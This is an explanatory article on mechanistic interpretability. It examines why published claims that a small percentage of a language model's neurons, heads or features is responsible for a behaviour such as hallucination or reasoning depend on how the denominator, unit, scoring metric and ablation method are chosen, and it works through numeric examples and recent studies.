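# Estimating what share of a neural network is responsible for a behaviour, and why percentages of "reasoning neurons" are fragile

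## What a percentage claim about a network asserts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. Researchers in the field often report that a small percentage of a language model's parts is responsible for something the model does. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate (state something plausible but false). *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studies reasoning and language through the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which intervening on roughly 5% of neurons restored 90% of a model's safety behaviour.

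The three figures look like measurements of the same quantity. They are not, and most of the difference lies in the words "responsible for".

### The parts that researchers count

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the result as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to:

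stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from some token positions to others, so a verb late in a sentence can depend on a subject near the start. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It computes a long list of numbers from the stream, each of which is the activation of one MLP neuron, and then multiplies that list by an output matrix to get back to the stream's width.

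Weights are the numbers in these matrices, set during training and fixed afterwards. They far outnumber the neurons. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers, a stream 2,560 numbers wide, and 10,240 MLP neurons per layer (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*). Each neuron reads the stream through two rows of weights and writes to it through one column, so it has 3 × 2,560 = 7,680 weights of its own.

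Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts that look unrelated to humans. Some researchers therefore count features instead. They train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a vector of activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are nonzero, and they treat each entry as one feature. Whoever trains the autoencoder chooses the length of the list. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used autoencoders whose lists are eight times as long as the original vectors.

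Neurons, heads, features and weights are all components here, since a researcher can count them and intervene on them. Researchers mostly use three operations. In ablation, they replace a component's activation with zero, an average or another value that lacks its normal information, and record what happens to the output. In activation patching, they replace the activation with the value the same component takes on another input. In attribution, they use gradients (how steeply the output changes as each activation changes) to estimate the effect of such replacements for all components at once, without carrying them out.

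### The formula and what each symbol hides

Most percentage claims have the same form. For a behaviour B,

share = |S| / N

where N is the number of components that could have been credited with B, and S is the set of those whose measured effect on B reaches some cut-off.

Cavus and colleagues, for example, searched for hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B. The candidates were all the MLP neurons, so N = 34 × 10,240 = 348,160. On one set of trivia questions, their method kept nine of them, a share of 9 / 348,160 = 0.0000259, or about 0.026 per thousand. Both numbers in that division depend on decisions the researchers made.

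N is the easiest to overlook. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The six neurons are in six different layers, which together hold 86,016 MLP neurons, so their share is 0.07 per thousand. As a share of the neurons in all 32 layers, it is 0.013 per thousand. One of the tests also leaves on four other neurons that matter for a large fraction of all prompts. If those are counted, the share is 10 out of 86,016, or 0.12 per thousand. The largest of these figures is about nine times the smallest, although the experiment is the same. The problem is worse with features, because a wider autoencoder raises N without changing the model.

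S depends on what counts as one component. Arora and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the same MLP block into components, using the task of matching verbs to subjects. They needed about 100 times fewer components when they counted neurons, which come before the output matrix, than when they counted the coordinates of the block's output. They also treated one neuron at two token positions as two components, which other researchers do not.

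Researchers measure B on a specific dataset, even when the headline uses a word such as "hallucination" for it. Cavus and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all ten times or never, dropping those it got right some of the time. Their nine neurons therefore separate consistent success from consistent failure.

The measured effect may be a neuron's weight in a classifier, a gradient-based estimate or a drop in accuracy after ablation, and these may rank components differently. The cut-off then determines what percentage of the ranked components is counted, and sometimes the cut-off is itself that percentage. Han and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution and took the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They chose 0.1% in advance and repeated the analysis with values from 0.05% to 5%, so the figure is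 not an estimate of how much of a network is responsible for reasoning. Their findings are about how much the sets for different tasks overlap and the effects of ablating them.

### Predicting, being necessary, being sufficient

Even with all of these terms fixed, "S is responsible for B" can mean at least three things.

It can mean that S predicts B, so an observer can tell from the activations of S alone whether the behaviour will occur. The hallucination figure began as a claim of this kind. Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on neuron activations, with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero, and identified the neurons that remained. This procedure does not intervene on the network, so the neurons it identifies may carry information about an answer without the rest of the model ever using that information.

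The claim can mean that S is necessary, so that the behaviour fails when only S is ablated. In a similar test, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model did a different task of the same broad type, and accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points.

Or it can mean that S is sufficient: the behaviour survives when S is left alone and the rest is ablated. *Faithfulness* and *completeness* are the usual scores for the last two claims. Let m be some measure of the behaviour, for example the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Following Arora and colleagues,

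faithfulness = (m with only S intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

and completeness is the same fraction with "everything except S intact" in place of "only S intact". "Everything" here means all the components under study. Suppose m is 4.0 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If keeping only S gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If removing S leaves 0.4, its completeness is 0.1. The ideal values are 1 and, confusingly for a word like completeness, 0.

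A small invented network shows how much the three readings can differ. It has 1,000 MLP neurons, and the behaviour is choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. Neurons A and B both fire on plural subjects, and either one is enough to switch on neuron C, which raises the score of "are". Neuron D also fires on plural subjects, more strongly than the other three, but no later part of the network uses its output. The remaining 996 neurons do nothing for this behaviour.

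A classifier that predicts the network's choice needs only one of the four neurons, since all four fire on the same sentences. If large weights are penalised, it will select D, which fires most strongly and so needs the smallest weight. Ablating the neurons one at a time breaks the behaviour only when C is removed, because A and B can substitute for each other and D has no effect. A search for the smallest set that works on its own finds C together with either A or B.

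| Question | Set | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Which smallest set does the penalised classifier keep? | D | 0.1% |
| Which neurons break the behaviour when ablated singly? | C | 0.1% |
| Which smallest set is enough with the rest ablated? | A and C, or B and C | 0.2% |
| Which neurons play any causal part? | A, B and C | 0.3% |

The first two rows agree on the percentage and have no neuron in common.

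Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use AND and OR gates of this sort to explain why necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. They also use "sufficient" in a second sense, to mean able to *restore* a behaviour when patched in from another run. If the invented network is run on a singular subject, patching in the activation that A had on a plural subject is enough to produce "are". The same is true of B and of C, though none of the three could sustain the behaviour with the other 999 neurons ablated. Restoring is easier because the rest of the network is still running and can pass the signal along. The safety figure of 5% is a claim about restoring.

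Authors differ on which of the two to test. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counts a component as necessary for subject–verb agreement if ablating it brings the model's preference for the right verb close to zero. It also reports sufficiency, but not faithfulness, on the grounds that "everything else" is hard to define when the candidate is a single component.

Real networks do contain arrangements like A and B. When Shilov and colleagues ablated all six of their "an" neurons, the model's predictions changed a great deal. The median KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, was 4.99, where zero means no change. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so a researcher who ablated neurons one at a time and kept those with a large effect might report that none of the six is responsible. When Shilov and colleagues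 kept the six and the four always-important neurons and ablated all the other MLP neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053, so the six pass both tests as a group.

However, they pass the second only within six layers, while the attention heads and the MLPs of the other 26 layers worked normally. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) limits its result in a similar way: a small set of neurons is necessary and sufficient for arithmetic within the MLPs of the late layers, with attention and the earlier layers intact. This is a good finding, but without that qualifier, "sufficient" would suggest that a few neurons can do arithmetic on their own.

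A set of neurons can also pass a causal test when it is larger than necessary. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, patched groups of 12 neurons to change a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In one model, patching only four of the 12 was enough. The experiment shows that the group can change the answer, but not whether a percentage should count all 12 neurons or only four.

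People often take evidence for one reading of a percentage claim as evidence for another. The nine neurons that Cavus and colleagues found in Gemma 3 4B predict hallucination well. Given one hallucinated and one faithful answer, the classifier scores the hallucinated one higher about 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Setting the nine neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small but statistically significant drop. Gao and colleagues found larger effects when they scaled their neurons up and down, but on a different behaviour. Amplifying them generally made models more willing to accept false premises, give way to a user's objections and follow harmful instructions. This shows that the neurons influence compliance, which is a weaker causal claim than saying they are necessary or sufficient for it.

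### Active neurons and interpretable neurons

Two other percentages circulate in the same literature, and readers easily mistake them for shares of responsibility.

A percentage claim may refer to the share of neurons that are active on a given token. In some models this is a simple count, because the activation function outputs exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) found that about 93% of the MLP activations in one such model, the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, were zero, leaving about 7% active. Most current language models have few exact zeros and many small values, so researchers must decide which values are small enough to ignore. Szatkowski and colleagues kept the largest activations in each layer and measured how many of the others they could set to zero while the model retained 99% of its accuracy. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B could lose about 63% of its MLP activations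 in this way, and the 27-billion-parameter version could lose 84%.

Gemma 3 4B is also the model with nine hallucination neurons, which make up 0.0026% of its 348,160 neurons. About 37% of the same neurons, or some 129,000, have to stay on for a typical token. The two figures are compatible because the second covers everything the model is doing at that moment, including grammar, topic and format, and the neurons it counts change from token to token. A low active share is not evidence that any particular behaviour depends on a small set of neurons.

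The other is the share of neurons that people can interpret. Published estimates range from almost none to almost all. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used one language model to write explanations of the neurons in another, GPT-2. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the explanations closely matched the activations of just over 1,000 neurons and failed for the vast majority. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, puts its result at about 1.7% by the most generous measure. Cammarata also estimates that in a recent model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. The two estimates use different models and tools, and Cammarata says the precise number depends on how far one looks into weak activations and what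 one counts as a single thing.

An interpretable share describes how well people understand the components, whether or not those components affect the behaviour. In the invented network above, neuron D would be the easiest to explain because it fires strongly on every plural subject, but it has no effect on the verb.

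## Choosing the behaviour, the tokens to score and the unit to count

Before testing any component, a researcher has to choose a task, a measure of how well the model does it, and a unit to count. All three choices affect the final percentage, and the unit alone can change it more than a hundredfold.

### One-token answers and long reasoning

The simplest behaviours to study are those that a model completes in a single token. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses Pythia-1B, a small open model, and sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". These form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one relevant detail and have different correct answers. Comparing them removes whatever the model does identically on both, such as working out that a verb comes next, and leaves what relates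 to whether the subject is singular or plural.

This precision limits what the result covers. Han and colleagues measured reasoning only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the answer, and excluded pairs whose two prompts differed in length. Their top 0.1% are therefore the neurons that matter at the moment of answering. The measurement could not detect neurons that help only at earlier positions, while the model reads the problem, or anything the model does while writing out its reasoning.

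Most current models write out their reasoning on hard problems, in a text called a chain of thought. Minimal pairs are hard to build for this text, because a small change to the question can change its length and wording, and because the relevant computation is spread over many positions. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tried to address this in a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 32 arithmetic word problems. The model solved 65.6% of them with a chain of thought and 31.3% without. The researchers copied each attention head's output at each reasoning token into a run without reasoning, at the point where the answer begins. No single head moved the output much towards what the model produced with reasoning, but sets of heads did when copied together. Zeroing the outputs of one of these sets lowered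 accuracy with reasoning to 0%, while zeroing a random set of heads lowered it to 37.5%.

Some of the resulting failures were not failures of reasoning, such as outputs that lost the phrase "The answer is", confused the worked example with the real problem, or contained corrupted numbers. A share based on free generation therefore includes components needed for any part of a well-formed answer. Using minimal pairs instead leaves out most of what people mean by reasoning.

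Studying free generation also takes a lot of compute. Scanning a single reasoning token took Dura and colleagues about 30 seconds on one GPU, even with such a small model, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reports that full circuit tracing of long chains is also computationally demanding. Working with whole sentences takes less compute. *Thought Anchors* (2025) averages each head's attention over pairs of sentences to find the sentences that later text draws on, though attention weights do not necessarily show causation.

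A middle way between the two kinds of task is to score single decisions within a reasoning chain. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) fed correct reasoning chains for logic puzzles to four models and recorded the probability each model gave to every token. The models were nearly certain of most tokens, because these were punctuation or followed directly from earlier text. The uncertain tokens were mainly of three kinds: which premise to use, whether to stop adding premises, and which rule to apply. For each kind, Nguyen and colleagues built minimal pairs by changing a fact or a rule in the prompt, and measured the model's preference at that one token. About 3% of the attention heads (30 of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B) were enough to restore nearly all of the preference for the right premise or rule. For the decision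 to stop, the same proportion of heads restored 60–85% of the preference.

This seems a good compromise, and it brings the percentage closer to measuring reasoning than a one-token task does. However, the researchers supply a correct chain for the model to follow, so the method does not test how the model would recover from its own mistakes. The method also considers only attention heads and excludes MLP neurons from the start. The 3% figure covers a single decision, and the sets of heads for different decisions overlap only partly, so a complete inference step involves more than 3% of the heads.

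### Logit difference, likelihood and accuracy

The same output can give very different measurements. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives a logit (raw score) of 5 to "are", 1 to "is" and 3.5 to "were", and ignore all other tokens. The probability of "are" is 0.81. Its negative log-likelihood (NLL), which rises as the token's probability falls, is −ln 0.81, or about 0.22. Suppose also that ablating a neuron that promotes the present tense lowers the logits of "are" and "is" by 2 each.

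| Score | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, "are" minus "is" | 4 | 4 |
| NLL of "are" | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Most likely token | "are" | "were" |

The neuron has no effect when measured by logit difference, but a large one when measured by NLL. Accuracy doesn't change if "are" only has to beat "is", but the model fails if it has to output "are". Logit difference is better for studying singular and plural because it leaves out tense. But it needs a specific wrong answer, and a paragraph of reasoning usually has no single wrong alternative at each token, so researchers who score long texts tend to use NLL.

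Accuracy is closest to what readers care about, but it is a poor score for ranking components because removing one rarely changes whether a whole problem comes out right. Accuracy also depends on what is counted. When Nguyen and colleagues ablated the heads for all three decisions in the model phi-4, the share of correct inference steps on their own puzzles fell to nearly zero. On two established logic benchmarks, where they counted only final answers, phi-4 still scored 35% and 41%. Those scores are close to chance, but a reader who didn't know the chance level might think that some reasoning had survived.

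Different scores can select nearly the same components. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares the change in the whole output distribution with similarity to a target vector inside the model, and the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons were nearly identical under both. Dura and colleagues also selected heads with two scores, one based on the whole distribution and the other on the margin between the correct token and its best rival. Ablating the resulting sets left accuracies of 0% and 6.25%, a difference of two problems out of 32. The choice of tokens to score has produced much larger differences.

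### Final-answer tokens after a chain of thought

A natural way to find the components that matter for solving a maths problem is to score the tokens of the final answer. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) tested this method on four models. Two are Qwen2.5 instruction-following models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two are the same sizes and were distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, meaning that DeepSeek trained them on R1's output. The problems came from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

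Mishra defined an attention head's importance as how much the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a chosen set of tokens rises when the head's output is replaced by its average. The calibration data were 128 chains of thought that had led to correct answers. Mishra ranked the heads by their importance for the final-answer tokens and again for the reasoning tokens, removed the lowest-ranked heads under each ranking, and compared accuracy on at least 500 new problems.

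The answer tokens carried almost no signal. A chain of thought usually states the result before the official answer, as in "so 12 pencils remain. The answer is 12," so the model only has to copy it. In the distilled 1.5B model, the NLL of the answer tokens was 0.00065, a probability above 99.9%. Deleting the reasoning text from the context raised the NLL by 1.65 and lowered the probability to roughly 19%. The other three models showed the same pattern, with answer-token NLLs between 0.00009 and 0.0036.

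| Model | NLL of answer tokens | Importance held by the top head | Accuracy lost by ranking on answer tokens, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 0.00065 | 97% | 27.6 (18.8 to 37.3) |
| Instruct, 1.5B | 0.00020 | 26% | 32.2 (26.4 to 38.6) |
| Distilled, 7B | 0.00009 | 99.6% | −1.1 (−18.6 to 21.2) |
| Instruct, 7B | 0.00362 | 60% | 20.5 (−7.4 to 38.4) |

In the distilled 1.5B model, one of the 336 heads accounts for 97% of the total importance score. That head ranked first in all five samples of calibration data, with a score 113 times that of the runner-up, and it also ranked first when Mishra scored the reasoning tokens. But the other 335 heads share the remaining 3% and end up in a nearly arbitrary order, so it would be misleading to report that "0.3% of heads hold 97% of the importance for reasoning".

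This order affects what happens when heads are removed. Mishra removed 40 heads from the distilled 1.5B model and 44 from the instruct one, enough to halve accuracy under the reasoning-token ranking. Removing the same number by the answer-token ranking left accuracy a further 27.6 and 32.2 points lower, close to zero. The gap was positive in all five repetitions for both models. At 7B there were only three repetitions, and in the distilled model they gave gaps of −7.2, +22.8 and −18.8 points. Mishra rightly treats that result as unresolved. The finding is firm only for two small models on one benchmark.

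As a control, Mishra also ranked heads on the answer tokens with the reasoning text removed, where the model is far from certain and the score has plenty of signal. This ranking did just as badly, falling 27.6 and 35.9 points short of the reasoning-token ranking, so a lack of signal cannot fully explain the poor results. A more likely explanation is that the model has to write several sentences of working to solve these problems, and neither answer-based score measures how much a head contributes to that writing.

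The reasoning-token score has the opposite weakness, because it averages over every token in the chain, including the near-certain ones that Nguyen and colleagues set aside. A head that keeps the sentences grammatical can therefore rank as high as one that picks the right operation. Mishra's recommendation to score reasoning tokens is well supported for pruning, where the aim is to keep the model working. It is less clear that the top-ranked heads should be called "reasoning heads", and Mishra's own attempt to separate reasoning-specific importance from general importance failed.

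The results also bear on how to test a chosen set, because NLL and accuracy can disagree. In the distilled 1.5B model, both measures favoured the reasoning-token ranking. The answer-token ranking raised the NLL of the reasoning text by 3.18 more and was much less accurate. In the 7B instruct model, the answer-token ranking was better by NLL (0.35 lower) but worse by accuracy (20.5 points lower). In the distilled 7B model, both measures slightly favoured the answer-token ranking. The conflict therefore appears in only one model, and the interval for that model's accuracy difference includes zero, although Mishra describes it as a disagreement at 7B in general.

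*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) provides some independent support. It compares seven algorithms for removing whole layers, using perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL), which should be lower in better models. When the algorithms chose which layers to remove so as to preserve a margin between right and wrong answers, higher perplexity went with *higher* accuracy in all six settings (median correlation +0.55). When they aimed to keep perplexity low, the correlation was negative in five of the six. Seven algorithms are too few for firm conclusions, but anyone who claims that a set of components is responsible for solving problems should check how many problems the model solves without those components.

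### Counting before or after the output matrix

Mishra counted heads because the effects of single neurons were too small to measure reliably. But a share of heads is not comparable to a share of neurons. The distilled 1.5B model has 250,880 MLP neurons, so one neuron is 0.0004% of the neurons, while one head is 0.3% of the heads. A head also has about 85 times as many weights as a neuron, not counting the matrices that several heads share.

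The choice of unit makes a large difference even within a single MLP block. Arora and colleagues found a 100-fold gap in size between equally faithful circuits made of neuron activations and those made of output coordinates. They measured it on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 minimal pairs for each of four sentence types and testing on 40 new pairs of each. They ranked components by a gradient-based attribution score. The result was similar in Gemma 2 2B, a model from another developer.

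The difference in the *share* is larger still. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP activations but only 4,096 output coordinates. For the same model and task, switching from outputs to activations divides the number of credited components by 100 and multiplies the number of candidates by 3.5, which makes the share about 350 times smaller.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations form a *privileged basis*, meaning that the architecture gives the individual coordinates a special role. An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, so training can make one neuron fire for plural nouns while its neighbours stay near zero. The output coordinates have no such role, because later layers read the residual stream through matrices that mix all of its coordinates. If one rotated the stream's coordinate system and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or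 writes to it, the model would behave identically. A concept therefore has no particular reason to line up with one output coordinate.

For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 and its column in the output matrix is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). It adds (3, 3, −3, 3) to the stream. Counting the components that carry the information gives one before the matrix and four after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the count after the matrix could be as high as 4,096.

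This explanation is a hypothesis, but the attribution scores fit it. Scores for activations varied more than scores for output coordinates and had more extreme values, so fewer components added up to the same total. The unit also affected where the circuit seemed to be. The top-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the top-scoring activations were spread more evenly through the network.

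Influential evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for small circuits depended on what was counted as a neuron and how neurons were ranked. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studied agreement in Pythia-70M and found that fewer than 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. *RelP* (2025) reports the same contrast. But Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of the vectors they studied, whether or not a nonlinear function came before it, and they worked with outputs and the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues counted activations instead, and ranked them with a better attribution method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the advantage of features disappeared.

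Even the original gap depends on whether one reports counts or shares. The autoencoders Marks and colleagues trained had 64 features for every coordinate of the original vector, so a 15-fold difference in the number of components becomes a 960-fold difference in the share. Their feature circuits could also include error terms, which represent everything an autoencoder fails to reproduce and are much larger than a neuron.

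### Which components are eligible

The denominator N also depends on which components are eligible for credit, and researchers restrict this group in several ways. The final circuit in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* has 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject of the sentence, in layers 1 to 12, and eight act at the last token, in layers 14 and 15. Pythia-1B has 16 layers with 8,192 neurons each, and a prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet" has five tokens. The same 18 neurons can therefore yield any of these figures:

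| Candidates | N | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the 14 eligible layers, at one position each | 114,688 | 0.016% |
| Neurons in all 16 layers | 131,072 | 0.014% |
| Neurons in all 16 layers, at each of five positions | 655,360 | 0.003% |

The one attention head, meanwhile, is 0.8% of the model's 128 heads.

Restricting the layers changes this percentage slightly but changes its meaning more. The researchers left out the MLP block of layer 0 at the subject because ablating it damaged the model's behaviour generally. They think this block may construct the information about grammatical number that the 18 neurons then pass along. If so, the circuit carries the information, but the part that creates it is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. They also picked some of the candidate neurons by hand and do not claim that 18 is the minimum. In their study of questions about state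 capitals, Arora and colleagues similarly excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset.

Counting positions separately affects the numerator too. In one of Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits, a neuron in layer 19 that responds to plural subjects appears at the subject, at the preposition after it and at the noun before the verb, so one neuron counts as three nodes. This is useful for sentences built from a template, because each position plays a fixed role and a neuron may matter at only one of them. For free text, where positions have no fixed roles, Marks and colleagues add up a component's effects over all positions, so that it counts once. The difference between the two methods grows with the length of the text. In a chain of thought of 500 tokens, a neuron that matters at one token is one of N components if positions are combined and one of 500 × N if they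 are counted separately.

In mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest current models, the percentage also depends on whether neurons that didn't run are counted. Each MLP block is split into many sub-blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose a layer has 64 experts with 1,000 neurons each, and the router sends each token to four. If 40 neurons in those four experts are responsible for a behaviour on some token, they are 1% of the neurons that ran and 0.06% of the neurons in the layer. Over a whole dataset, the router will use more than four experts, so the number of neurons that ran at least once will be between 4,000 and 64,000, depending on how varied the prompts are. Attention heads usually avoid this problem because they run on every token.

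## Removing components: ablation and activation patching

After settling the task, the measure and the unit, a researcher can test what the components do. The usual method is to overwrite some activations in the middle of a run and see how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in":

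1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value and let the later layers recompute.
4. Compare the outputs of the two corrupted runs.

If the model answers "Paris" only after the researcher overwrites the component, the component matters for the answer. The researcher then repeats the last two steps for every other component. Ablation usually works in the opposite direction. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and overwrites a component with a value that lacks the relevant information. The output gets worse if the component matters.

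The second prompt determines which information the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda give several options for "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian translation reveals the components that track the language, and activations from "The Louvre is in" reveal those that handle the landmark. Contrasting "in the city of" with "in the country of" reveals those that select which fact to recall. Whichever pair is used, patching components that behave identically on both prompts has no effect, so they aren't counted in the numerator of the share.

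### Replacement values

Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 2 after singular subjects and 6 after plural ones, and that each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "are" relative to "is". On a plural prompt, the measured importance of this neuron depends on the replacement value:

| Replacement | New activation | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 |
| Mean over singular and plural prompts | 4 | 1 |
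| Value from a random prompt | 2 or 6 | 2 or 0 (average 1) |
| Value from the paired singular prompt | 2 | 2 |

If the cut-off is 1.5, the neuron counts as responsible under zero and paired replacement but not under the other two.

*Zero ablation* removes the neuron's entire activation, including the background level of 2 present in every sentence. Later layers may rely on that level, and zero is an abnormal input for them because the neuron never falls below 2 here.

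*Mean ablation* removes what varies across a dataset and preserves what is constant. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider this useful because it isolates a narrow task from things like general grammar processing. But the result depends on the dataset. If the neuron is silent in most English text, its mean over such text is close to zero, and mean ablation is almost the same as zero ablation. The mean may also be a value the neuron never takes, such as 4 in the example.

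*Resampling* replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen prompt. This value is realistic but carries information about the wrong prompt. *Counterfactual ablation* uses the activation from a paired prompt, so it removes only the information that differs between the two. It tends to keep the model closest to normal operation, but it needs well-matched pairs, which may not exist for a general behaviour such as reasoning.

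Researchers usually add *noise*, in the form of large random numbers, to the embeddings of the key words (the vectors that represent those input tokens) rather than to a single component. They then test which clean activations restore the answer. The noise destroys an uncertain amount of information and leaves the other words intact. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping the key words for similar ones. When they restored groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the largest effect was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. In a smaller GPT-2, noise made one attention head appear harmful, although earlier work had shown that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, but they call their evidence tentative. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping words gave the sharper result.

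### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which a replacement can harm the output. *Deletion* removes information that the model needed, and is the only one of the two that reflects the component's importance. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so that the model processes the input as if it were a different one or receives contradictory signals that did not occur in training.

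Their solution is to replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and let M(x; a) be its output when the component is fixed at a. Then

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)) over the task's inputs

where L measures how far apart the two outputs are. Li and Janson start from the mean and search for a* by gradient descent.

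No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than a*. The average loss of a random replacement is an average over the constants it draws from, so it cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant. If zero or mean ablation gives a higher loss than a*, the excess must come from spoofing, because a* contains no more information about the input than they do.

Li and Janson found a large excess when they tested attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. The ablation method also changed how the components ranked. The rank correlation with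 counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

The choice of replacement values also affects how well a small circuit appears to perform. Li and Janson searched for circuits that kept 1,000 connections and ablated the rest. The circuits they found with optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best they found with counterfactual ablation, 62% less than with mean ablation and 88% less than with resampling. A researcher who fixed the permitted loss and looked for the smallest circuit would therefore report a smaller share of the network with optimal ablation.

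The smaller share is not necessarily the true one. The fitted constants are the same for every prompt, but they can contain anything that all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a name. A circuit tested this way does not have to compute that information itself. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, since every possible value of a component may give the model some information.

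### Normal values in abnormal combinations

Values copied from real runs can still put the model in an abnormal state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which all natural activation vectors lie within some distance of a centre. For example, if the centre is (0, 0) and the distance is 1, then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) could both be natural vectors. Copying the second neuron's value from the second vector into the first gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside the natural region because its length is 1.27. With enough patches, such cases are certain to occur. Neuron-level experiments can have this problem because they overwrite some coordinates of a vector and keep the rest.

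To find out how often the problem leads to wrong conclusions, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention pushed later activations out of their natural state. Turning them off showed which interventions had produced the expected answer only because of the pathways. The most vulnerable method trains a direction in activation space until swapping activations along it changes the answer. On a pronoun task, pathways that involved individual neurons leaving their normal range supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of this method's successes.

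Results for unmodified models were more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the share was about 30% on subject–verb agreement, but only for a trained method that was barred from using the directions known to matter. Ordinary patching therefore seems fairly safe from this error. However, the check can miss abnormal combinations of neurons when each neuron is within its normal range, as in the two-neuron example.

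### Which components to overwrite, and in which run

A researcher who suspects that a set S is responsible can overwrite S or everything else, and can start from a clean or a corrupted run. Miller and colleagues list the four combinations:

| Prompt | Components overwritten | Source of the new values | Expected result if S is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | S | Corrupted prompt | The behaviour fails |
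| Clean | Everything except S | Corrupted prompt | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | S | Clean prompt | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Everything except S | Clean prompt | The behaviour stays absent |

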